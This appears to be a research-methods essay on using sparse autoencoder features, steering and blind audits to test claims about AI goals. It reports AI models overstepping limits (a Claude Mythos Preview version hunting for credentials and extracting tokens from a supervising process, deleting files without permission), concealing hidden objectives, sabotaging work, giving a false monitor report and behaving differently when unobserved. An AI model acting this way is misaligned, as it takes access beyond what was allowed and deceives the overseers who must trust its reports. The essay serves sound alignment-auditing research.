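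For the coding assistant, researchers would run the same reports through a copy of the model with random weights and train an SAE on the copy's activations. If a feature from that SAE separates omitted failures from admitted ones as well as the original feature does, a cue as simple as the word "failed" may be enough to tell them apart. Passing this test is only weak evidence about the assistant's goals, because any model that has learned English should pass it.

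### The model before safety and agent training

A more demanding comparison uses the pretrained model, before the developer has trained it to be a safe assistant or to carry out tasks. Suppose both versions read the same set of reports:

| Model | Fires on reports that omit the failure | Fires on reports that mention it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
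| Pretrained model | 24% | 10% | 14 points |

The pretrained model did not write the reports and has no record as an assistant to protect, so its 14 points most likely come from how the reports read. Only the other 6 could come from the later training. A developer that published only the top row would report an effect more than three times as large as the part that could support a claim about the model's goals.

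Researchers should run the model under study and its control on identical text. If each model generates its own text, the comparison will mix changes inside the model with changes in its writing. Researchers should also report how well the SAE reconstructs each model's activations, since an SAE trained on one version may fit the other poorly.

Finding the feature in the pretrained model doesn't rule out that the assistant has the goal, because further training can put an existing feature to new use. This seems to happen in emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located persona directions before creating any misaligned model, then tested them against matched random controls. It argues that the harmful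 training draws on personas the model already has.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features in four open-weight models before and after training that produces emergent misalignment. The training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the features that affected behavior, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. A report therefore needs to include how much a feature's activity changed, not just whether the feature was present before training.

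### A matched model trained without the suspected cause

Almost any additional training changes many features, so a before-and-after comparison needs a second model that went through similar training without the suspected cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) includes a good set of such models. The OpenAI team fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o on bad answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions per subject, and other copies on correct answers to the same questions. The copies trained on bad answers became broadly misaligned, for instance suggesting a bank robbery to a user who needed money, but those trained on correct answers did not.

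The researchers narrowed down the features in three steps:

1. They started with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activity on 44 test prompts had risen most in nine misaligned models.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

The strongest of the ten features, called "toxic persona", fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

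Part of this result was guaranteed, because the team had chosen features that rose in the nine misaligned models. The models trained on correct answers provide a real test, because the feature could have risen in them too. The models trained on subtly wrong answers also provide one, because they played no part in the ranking.

None of the ten features has a label about deception. Six labels relate directly or loosely to sarcasm, and others to fiction and first-person narrative. A team monitoring only features labeled "deception" would have missed the ones that mattered most here.

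Comparison with the matched models doesn't rule out side effects of the bad answers. Obviously wrong advice reads like a joke, and training on it tended to activate the sarcasm features. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. Both kinds of training produced misalignment, so some of the change in features probably reflects the tone of the examples.

The toxic persona feature also became substantially more active in models that passed the behavioral test, scoring 0% on misalignment after training on data with 5% bad answers. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see the increased activity as a possible early warning, which is plausible because the misalignment score did rise with more bad data. But a developer who saw the same increase in a new model would not know whether it was an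 early warning or a false alarm.

The study's evidence is stronger than most evidence from features, but it supports a claim about a persona more than a claim about a goal. The researchers counted answers as misaligned if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and a model can play such a character without pursuing any goal across conversations.

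Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehavior was, a grading model could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they ranked features by activity on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they needed a test of the known misbehavior to find out which features caused it.

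A developer can rarely afford to repeat all of a commercial model's training with one component left out. A cheaper option is to fine-tune two copies of the same checkpoint on the same coding tasks, one with reports that hide failures and the other with reports that disclose them, keeping the number and length of the reports equal. The result shows what effect the suspected cause can have, but not whether it had that effect in the commercial model.

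### Models known to have the goal

The comparisons described so far test for false alarms. To test whether the method can detect a real goal, researchers need a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a goal. They then run the same analysis on it and on control models that lack that goal.

The number of models matters more here than the number of transcripts. Suppose a feature is more active in every model with the goal than in every model without it. If the feature had nothing to do with the goal, the chance of such a perfect split would be:

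| Models with the goal | Models without it | Chance of a perfect split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4% |

Thousands of transcripts from one organism give a precise estimate for that organism but say little about other models.

*Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, a small independent study by Hoffend, followed up an earlier analysis of a public version of Llama 3.3 70B. The developers of this version had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it does so. In the earlier analysis, the model read 3,573 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other confessed it. After a Bonferroni correction, 43 of 65,536 SAE features were significantly more active on the concealing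 responses.

Two of the features have fairly innocent descriptions. Feature 6725 fires on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 fires on praise for the user's question. Both are common ways to dodge a question, but honest assistants use them too.

The follow-up ran the same responses through earlier stages of the organism's training. Together with the first analysis, which included the original chat model, it gives these differences in average activity between concealing and confessing responses:

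| Feature | Original chat model | After reading about the flaws | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the features for deflecting questions emerge only after the final stage. This fits feature 6725 reasonably well. For feature 53054, the conclusion depends on the baseline. The final training seems to have created the difference if the baseline is the previous stage, but only doubled an existing difference if the baseline is the original chat model, which had no objective to hide. Feature 57634 separated the responses better in the original model than in the finished organism.

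The study has other weaknesses, several of which Hoffend points out. It covers one model organism and one layer, and it included no feature steering. The responses appear to come from the data used to train the final model to conceal its objective, so some features may reflect familiar text. One of the five features listed as passing the Bonferroni correction has a p-value about six times the threshold. The effect also disappeared when the analysis included the whole conversation.

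Hoffend averaged the activations over each response before applying the SAE, which is unusual and can give a different result from averaging the feature's strengths. If a feature's value before the cutoff at zero is 4 on one token and −6 on the next, its average strength is 2, but its strength on the averaged activation is 0. Averaging first can therefore hide brief bursts of activity.

Hoffend also tested whether the organism caters to reward models more than to other audiences. Each prompt attributed a style preference, such as a preference for bullet points, to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The organism's answers matched the stated preference 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers, with 750 answers per audience. Hoffend found no sign of special treatment for reward models, though a test of this size would probably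 miss a difference of less than about 4 percentage points.

This experiment lacked a basic control, a set of prompts with no stated preference. The automatic check for bullet points, for example, accepted any answer with more than three line breaks, so many ordinary answers would pass it without a stated preference. For two of the audiences, exactly 600 of the 750 answers matched. This would happen if four of the five style checks accepted every answer and the fifth accepted none, in which case the audience could not have affected the score.

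## Testing whether the feature causes the behavior

A "deception" feature might have an accurate label and fire whenever a coding assistant leaves a failed test out of its report, yet have no effect on what the assistant writes. Networks carry a lot of information that they don't use. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that language models encoded linguistic properties their task did not require, and that a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much a property mattered for behavior. To learn whether the assistant uses the feature, researchers have to change the feature's activation while the model runs.

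### Editing one feature and nothing else

Researchers can set the feature's strength to zero, which they call ablation, or steer with it at other strengths. For the coding assistant, the procedure might be:

1. Collect transcripts in which a test has failed, and cut each one off just before the assistant writes its report.
2. Let the unmodified assistant write 20 reports from each cut-off point, and record how often they omit the failure.
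3. Do the same with the feature off, and then at several other strengths.
4. Mix all the reports together and have raters judge them without knowing which edit produced which.

The edit has to leave everything else in the activation alone. Write $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the list of feature strengths, $D$ for the feature directions, $b$ for the SAE's constant and $e$ for its reconstruction error, so that $h = b + Dz + e$. To change the strengths from $z$ to $z'$, researchers compute

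$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

The error cancels, so the model receives its own activation plus the intended change. If $z' = z$, nothing changes, which is a convenient test for bugs.

For instance, the activation for "I won't tell her" was (3.1, 5.4, 2.0, 2.3), and the secrecy feature had a strength of 2 and the direction (0, 0, 1, 0). Turning the feature off gives (3.1, 5.4, 0, 2.3). Researchers who instead pass on the edited reconstruction, without the error, give the model (3, 5.5, 0, 2), which also changes three numbers that have nothing to do with secrecy.

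In a real model, these unintended changes can be larger than the effect of the feature. Suppose the assistant omits failures at these rates:

| What the rest of the model receives | Reports that omit the failure |
|---|---|
| The original activation | 40% |
| The SAE's reconstruction, with no feature changed | 28% |
| The SAE's reconstruction, with the feature off | 25% |

The first and last rows differ by 15 points, but 12 of these come from replacing the activation with an imperfect copy, so attributing the whole difference to the feature would be a mistake. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoided this mistake in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without it, as in the last two rows. Their method isolates the feature's effect, but in a model the SAE has already altered, so the error-preserving edit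 is better for claims about the assistant people use.

### Strengths, side effects and the natural range

A report on such an experiment should include:

- how strongly the feature fires when nobody interferes, both in general and in the transcripts of interest;
- every strength the researchers tried, including those that had no effect;
- the dose-response curve, which shows how the behavior changes as the strength rises;
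- side effects on other abilities and on the length and style of the output;
- the effects of random directions of equal size.

Suppose the feature usually has a strength between 2 and 6 when the assistant omits a failure, and never exceeds 10 in ordinary use. The results might look like this:

| Feature strength | Reports that omit the failure | Range for 95 of 100 random directions | Coding tasks solved |
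|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30% | | 72% |
| 0 | 22% | 27–33% | 72% |
| 6 | 37% | 26–34% | 71% |
| 10 | 41% | 24–37% | 68% |
| 50 | 9% | 5–52% | 20% |

Up to a strength of 10, omissions increase with the strength of the feature, and the increase is larger than for nearly all the random directions. This is good evidence that the feature affects omissions. But turning the feature off removes only about a quarter of them, so most must have another cause or reach the output by another route. The last row is nearly worthless as evidence, because the edit has wrecked the assistant and many random directions do the same. A team that published only that row could claim that the feature makes reports more honest.

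Turning a feature off can mean different things. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares setting a component to zero with setting it to its average over a dataset, and measures both on one scale. If a feature fires at 3 in the reports of interest and averages 2 elsewhere, setting it to zero removes three units, while setting it to its average removes one. The choice hardly matters for a rare feature, because its average is close to zero.

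The relative size of an edit also depends on the length of the activation it changes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steered a Qwen model by adding a vector of length 1,000. The activations had an average length of 1,577 in the prompt but only about 840 in the model's reply. The vector therefore made the reply's activations 57% longer, compared with the roughly 18% expected from the prompt average. Researchers should report the steering strength both as a multiple of the feature's natural maximum and as a share of the activation's length.

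The first systematic test of steering on a commercial model already found side effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after the Claude 3 Sonnet study, tested 29 of that model's features, all related to social bias or political views. At steering factors between −5 and 5, the model answered general knowledge questions about as accurately as usual. Outside that range, which was the same for all 29 features, its accuracy dropped sharply.

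In Anthropic's steering experiments, features often had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Turning up a feature for "gender bias awareness" across the range of steering strengths raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed how often the model chose anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic pointed out that it had identified the features by the contexts in which they fire, and that there was no inherent reason for those contexts to match the features' effects.

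A feature's effect can also differ from one prompt to the next. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores for possible next words changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, tended to have more orderly effects than features linked to operations such as copying a word, where the effect depends on the word being copied. A concealment feature might well resemble the operation features, since its effect would depend on what there is to conceal. Researchers should therefore test it on several kinds of tasks and report the results for each separately.

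### How many random directions

Pushing a model's activations hard enough in any direction will change what it writes. To see whether the feature is special, researchers steer with random directions of the same length and count how many shift the behavior at least as much as the feature does. If 5 of 100 do, then

$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{100 + 1} = \frac{6}{101} \approx 0.06$$

The calculation adds 1 because the feature itself counts as one of the 101 directions. A p-value of 0.06 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is imprecise. If 5% of all possible directions have an effect this large, a sample of 100 could easily contain anywhere from 1 to 10 of them, giving a p-value between 0.02 and 0.11.

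The number of random directions limits how small the p-value can get. With 100 directions, it can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01, even if the feature has a larger effect than all of them. A threshold of 0.0025, as in the earlier example for 20 features, requires at least 399 directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* began with five random directions, for which the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. It then extended the test to 50 directions at one strength, which lowered the limit to 1/51.

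Random directions are also a fairly weak baseline, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with any particular direction the model uses. Random features from the same dictionary are usually a harder comparison, because the SAE learned them from real activations. If the "deception" feature has a larger effect than random directions but not random features, the result may only mean that features in general affect the output.

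### When an edit works for the wrong reason

A successful edit can still mislead us about how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one input to another. They began with a network small enough to check by hand, which takes a number $x$, stores it as the three numbers $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$.

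Suppose the network is processing 1, so its state is (1, 0, 1). A researcher copies over part of the state from a run on 3, which is (3, 0, 3), but only along the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The state becomes (2, 1, 1), and the output, which is twice the second number plus the third, becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network normally uses the third number, which the edit did not change, even though the edit seems to have found where the network stores its input. The edit worked by using the difference in the first number, which never affects the output, to change the second, which can affect the output but is normally 0.

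Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", using information about which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying activations along it changes the answer. They applied it inside an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each edit removed. A value above 100% means the model assigned a higher score to the wrong name on average.

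| What the researchers copied | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction can't affect the output by itself, yet removing it eliminated most of the effect. Copying the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. In the residual stream, all three edits worked about equally well, as one would expect if the model uses that direction. "Disconnected" there meant only that three important attention heads don't read that part. The researchers even found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing its weights with random numbers.

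Other researchers dispute this interpretation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe an equivalent view, in which the layer contains two signals that normally cancel out. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. They trace most of this excess to DAS training, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

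SAE features are less prone to this problem, because SAEs aren't trained to find features that affect behavior, and Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely in the residual stream. But a team that steers with a thousand features and keeps the most effective one is also selecting for large effects. A simple check uses two transcripts, one in which the assistant omits the failure and one in which it doesn't. The team copies only the feature's strength from one to the other, then separately copies the whole activation, and compares the effects. If copying only the feature's strength has a larger effect, the model doesn't produce the excess on its own.

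Strong edits cause a related problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes hidden pathways, parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output once an edit pushes the activations outside their usual range. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the idea by planting such pathways in pretrained language models without changing how the models behaved on the test prompts. On a task about gender, 81–100% of the successful DAS edits worked mainly through planted pathways of a type visible in single units. This result provides little evidence about how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models, but it shows that optimized edits readily work through them when they exist.

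Changing a feature's strength can create a combination of activations that doesn't normally occur, even if the experimenter keeps the reconstruction error and stays below the feature's natural maximum. For example, a secrecy feature at full strength is natural in a spy story but may never occur in a report on a software test. It is safer to use strengths that the feature reached in other transcripts of the same task.

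### When an edit fails although the model uses the feature

If turning a feature off changes nothing, the model may have another way to produce the same behavior. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation across ordinary text after removing single attention heads, although the compensation was imperfect and varied between heads.

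Suppose two features can each lead the coding assistant to omit a failure:

| Features turned off | Reports that omit the failure |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| First | 29% |
| Second | 30% |
| Both | 8% |

If either of two features can produce the behavior without the other, a team that tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Turning off groups of related features helps, but the number of possible groups grows quickly, so the team should choose them in advance. Some of the relevant information may also be in the reconstruction error, which the recommended edit preserves by design. A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

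The opposite mistake is to attribute too much to a component because removing it is disruptive. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden change disturbs other regions that control singing.

An ablation can also fail simply because the feature was already off. Bal's small independent audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), looked for such features in toy models, where the true concepts are known. Researchers often consider a concept found if some SAE feature points in almost the same direction. Bal matched each of 22 concepts to its closest feature and checked whether the feature fired when the concept was present. In a good SAE, 2 of the 22 features (9%) never did, although their directions matched almost perfectly. In a deliberately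 poor SAE, 17 (77%) never did.

The audit's abstract misleadingly describes the 77% as a share of features that passed the standard test for a match. The 77% is a share of all 22 of the poor SAE's features, only about a tenth of which passed that test. In a later run with fixed settings, 18 of the poor SAE's features passed, and 3 of those (17%) never fired. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small. Seven passed a more lenient test, and one of the matched features never fired, but seven features are far too few to estimate a rate.

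Some features that never fired for a concept were still very good for steering toward it. This happened when a model stored two concepts as opposite ends of one axis. Suppose confession is at one end and concealment at the other. An SAE might learn one feature for the axis, which fires on confession and is off during concealment, since activation strengths can't be negative. Ablating the feature while the model conceals something changes nothing because it is already off, but subtracting its direction makes the model conceal more. In all five such cases, ablation had exactly no effect, while steering moved the intended concept 143 to 310 times as much as the average other concept.

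A successful steering demonstration doesn't show that the feature was active when the model misbehaved without steering. Researchers can check this with almost no extra work by running the relevant transcripts through the SAE before they edit any activations.

### Using attribution to choose features

Steering with every feature in a dictionary of two million would take far too long, so researchers must choose which to test. The OpenAI study of persona features ranked features by how much their activity rose after harmful training. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compared this ranking with attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular reply.

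They start from the loss $L$, which is lower the more probable the model considers the reply. For an activation $a$ and a feature direction $d$, they ask how much the loss would rise if the part of $a$ along $d$ took its average value, $\bar{a} \cdot d$. Running the model again for every feature would be too expensive, so they estimate the answer from the gradient $g$, which gives the slope of the loss:

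$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

If the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit along $d$, and the activation is 3 units above average, then $\delta = 0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. Returning the feature to its average would make the reply about 45% less likely, since $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$. A feature at its average activation scores zero, even if its slope is much steeper. Such a feature did not contribute to this reply, although it could be excellent for steering.

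Dupre la Tour and Mossing then took pairs of replies to the same prompt, one good and one bad, and subtracted one attribution from the other. They measured activations on the shared prompt, so a high score means that a feature active before the reply began favored the bad version.

The first of two experiments used 35 pairs of replies from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Both experiments tested the top 100 features from each ranking by steering, and compared the effects with the typical range for random features. In both, more of the features chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the bad behavior, and their average effect was larger.

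Of the features tested, the same one had the largest effect in both experiments. Turning it up in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The web passages that activated it most were political arguments, and the researchers named it "provocative" after seeing how it changed the model's writing. A search for "deception" or "flattery" would probably have missed it.

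Attribution assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the actual and the average activation. If it doesn't, the estimate can be badly wrong. The formula also uses the activation itself rather than the SAE's encoder, so a feature that is off in the SAE can still score highly. Steering is therefore still needed as a separate test, and reports should state whether the features they single out were firing.

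### Steering Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used steering on earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview to investigate some of the model's more aggressive actions. In one transcript, the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched the file system for access tokens, then tried to extract them from the memory of a supervising process. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" activated intermittently, and most strongly when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

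Readers could easily take this feature for an attraction to risk. Anthropic tested its influence by generating new continuations of the transcript with the feature's direction added or subtracted. Subtracting it reduced the search for credentials, and the model went about the task by ordinary means. But adding a moderate amount also reduced the search, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Several possible explanations of the feature make different predictions:

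| What the feature might do | Search when turned down | Search when turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Drives the model toward risky actions | Less | More |
| Warns the model against risky actions | More | Less |
| Brings risky actions to mind and, when strong, triggers refusal | Less | Perhaps more at first, then less |
| Nothing specific; any strong edit interrupts the search | Less | Less |

The result contradicts the first two explanations. Anthropic favors the third, and reports that moderate steering in some other settings increased the bad behavior before refusals took over, but it published no data for those settings. The fourth explanation doesn't explain why the model specifically objected that the task was unsafe, but it could explain the effect of turning the feature down. Results for random directions would have helped settle this, but Anthropic reported none for this experiment. The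 experiment also used a single transcript, and its error bars cover only the variation between continuations of that transcript.

Still, the result is a serious problem for interpreting the feature as a motive. Strengthening a motive for risky action should produce more risky action, at least until the model breaks down, but Anthropic says that the refusals began well before that point. The feature seems closer to a representation of risk, which can be active whether the model goes ahead or refuses. Its activation during the search shows that the model represented the action as risky, but not that the risk was any part of why it acted.

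The representations that consistently affected destructive actions had little to do with destruction. Anthropic cut off transcripts just before the model took a drastic step without permission, such as deleting files, and resampled what came next. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. These directions came from contrasting sets of text, not from the SAE. In transcripts without steering, the positive-emotion representations were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones, which makes it more plausible that they affect the model's behavior in normal use.

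Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A steering result from an early version may not hold for the released model, so developers should repeat the most important tests on the final version.

A separate experiment, also on an earlier version, had better controls. Anthropic built three vectors related to evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that someone may be testing it. The vectors represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. Each was the difference between activations on prompts with the concept and activations on similar prompts without it. The control vectors came from ordinary contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic subtracted each vector from the model's activations at a tenth of their typical length, roughly the largest amount that didn't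 produce odd output.

Suppressing evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behavior in automated tests, mainly by making the model more willing to help users with harmful requests. The increase in deception was small and came from slight score changes, with no transcript rated above 4 out of 10. The control vectors had smaller or nonsignificant effects, so the effects probably depended on what the vectors represented.

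The experiment supports the claim that these representations affect behavior, but the reason is less clear. The model might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or it might have learned during safety training to refuse requests in prompts that look like tests. Anthropic says only that it used "several" control vectors. The number matters because, with five controls, even a vector with a larger effect than all of them would have a p-value of 1/6.

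## Blind audits and comparisons with other methods

Steering can show that a feature affects a model's behavior, but researchers can still infer the wrong goal from that effect. A blind audit tests this inference directly. The organizers train a model to have a goal, and investigators try to identify it without being told. Because the organizers know the goal, they can check the investigators' conclusion, which nobody can do for a commercial model.

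### Setting up a blind audit

Suppose a developer wants to find out whether SAE features would reveal that a coding assistant is trying to avoid correction. The audit could run as follows:

1. Train 20 copies of the assistant to pursue various hidden goals, such as avoiding correction or promoting one cloud provider, and train them not to admit it.
2. Train 20 clean copies on similar data without a goal.
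3. Check both sets for side effects that could give the guilty copies away.
4. Assign investigators to tools at random. One group might only chat with the models, while another also gets SAE features. Both get the same time and the same number of attempts.
5. Before the first audit, write down what counts as finding the goal and how many guesses an investigator may make.
6. Have people who don't know which tools an investigator used grade the reports.
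7. Count accusations against clean copies as well as goals found.

The clean copies matter because investigators who know that every model is guilty will keep looking until something seems suspicious, and in a dictionary of millions of features they will find it. The results might look like this:

| Tools | Goals found, of 20 | Clean copies accused, of 20 | Share of accusations that would be right if 10% of models had a hidden goal |
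|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 10 | 1 | 53% |
| Chat and SAE features | 12 | 6 | 18% |

The group with features found 12 goals and the other group found 10, but a developer should trust the feature group's accusations much less. The difference in goals found could easily be due to chance. The organizers would need about 170 audits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 35% to 50%.

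Checking for side effects of training is easy to skip. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that some models in *AuditBench*, their public set of models with planted behaviors, continued past the end of an answer and made up the user's next message. This happened because a bug had replaced the assistant's replies with user messages in about 11% of one method's training pairs. They retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In an audit that includes copies without planted behaviors, a quirk like this could let investigators pick out the altered models without learning anything about their goals.

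Few published audits include clean models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does. The researchers trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and Bowman then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

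Someone flipping a coin for each model would do as well 1 time in 32, and someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed which ones would do so 1 time in 10. Two clean models are also too few to show much about how often an auditor makes false accusations. An auditor who wrongly accused 78% of clean models would still clear both about 5% of the time. Bowman also had some reason for suspicion, since one of the benign models had given a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor.

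The audit relied on transcripts, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Even so, the automated agent by itself caught only one of the three. It had flagged incriminating transcripts for the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the blind audit most relevant to features. The audited model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits. It did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things that users wouldn't want.

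*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reused this model and described how it got its motive. The developers first trained it on text that included made-up documents about a nonexistent Oxford study. The study supposedly showed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The other five serve as an extra check, because a model that also acts on them has learned more than the 47 habits it was taught.

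The auditors had to identify the model's motive, not just list its habits. The game therefore tests a goal claim in the strict sense, because the answer is a single aim that explains behavior in many situations.

Three of the four human teams found the objective, which shows that a blind audit of a language model can work, but four teams are too few to say how often. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Comparing tools is even harder. If the three successful teams had a useless tool that the fourth team lacked, the one failure would still fall on the team without it a quarter of the time. Teams also differ in skill, and nobody can repeat the audit, because they know the answer after the first attempt.

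Interpretability tools helped auditors win this game by helping them trace the model's odd behavior back to the training data that had caused it, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Investigators thus used features to decide where to look, and learned what the goal was from the documents about the fake study. An outside auditor of a commercial model will rarely have the training data, and a goal that arose by accident may have no document that describes it.

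### AI agents play the same game

AI agents can play the same auditing game many times because each run starts without memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, gave an agent chat, data search and interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

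Pooling attempts helps with almost any tool. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed about 43% of the time, so a comparison of tools has to give each tool the same number of attempts as well as the same amount of time. The researchers also tested their agent on the game they had used to develop it, and they warned that its results there might not be representative.

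Anthropic found that interpretability tools and data search were key to winning. But the SAE's usefulness depended on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the fake study. They suspected that the successful SAE had served as a complicated search engine for incriminating data.

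Their own experiment removed that advantage. They trained an SAE on generic data only and compared it with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the text back into an activation. Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

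$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The text replaces the SAE's list of features, so nobody has to label features. The paper's NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original paper. An AI investigator can spoil a blind audit if its training data described the audit. Without access to the target's training data, agents with an NLA found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably raise the success rate in any configuration, including those with access to the training data. They surfaced features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected those habits.

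For a goal claim, this is probably the most informative negative result about SAEs. The features led investigators to things the model did, and left out the reason. It still concerns one model, one SAE and one goal, and the game was not quite even:

- The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned about the fake study. The SAE had no such help.
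- The researchers read activations just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through named specific biases but never the reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have picked the wrong layer.
- They revised an earlier grading rule that, in their view, gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. They did freeze the new rule before applying it to all the runs.

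The game also has only one target, a model that does have a hidden goal, so the success rates don't measure false positives. This gap is serious for NLAs because their text can read like a confession. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training objective does not penalize false additions that leave the reconstruction unchanged.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much one false claim affects an explanation's match to its activation. Given an explanation and 40 activations, a scoring model picked the matching activation 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% of the time after the researchers made one claim in the explanation false. The false claim raised the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, compared with about 24 degrees for an explanation of a different activation. An explanation could therefore reconstruct an activation very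 well and still contain a false sentence about avoiding detection.

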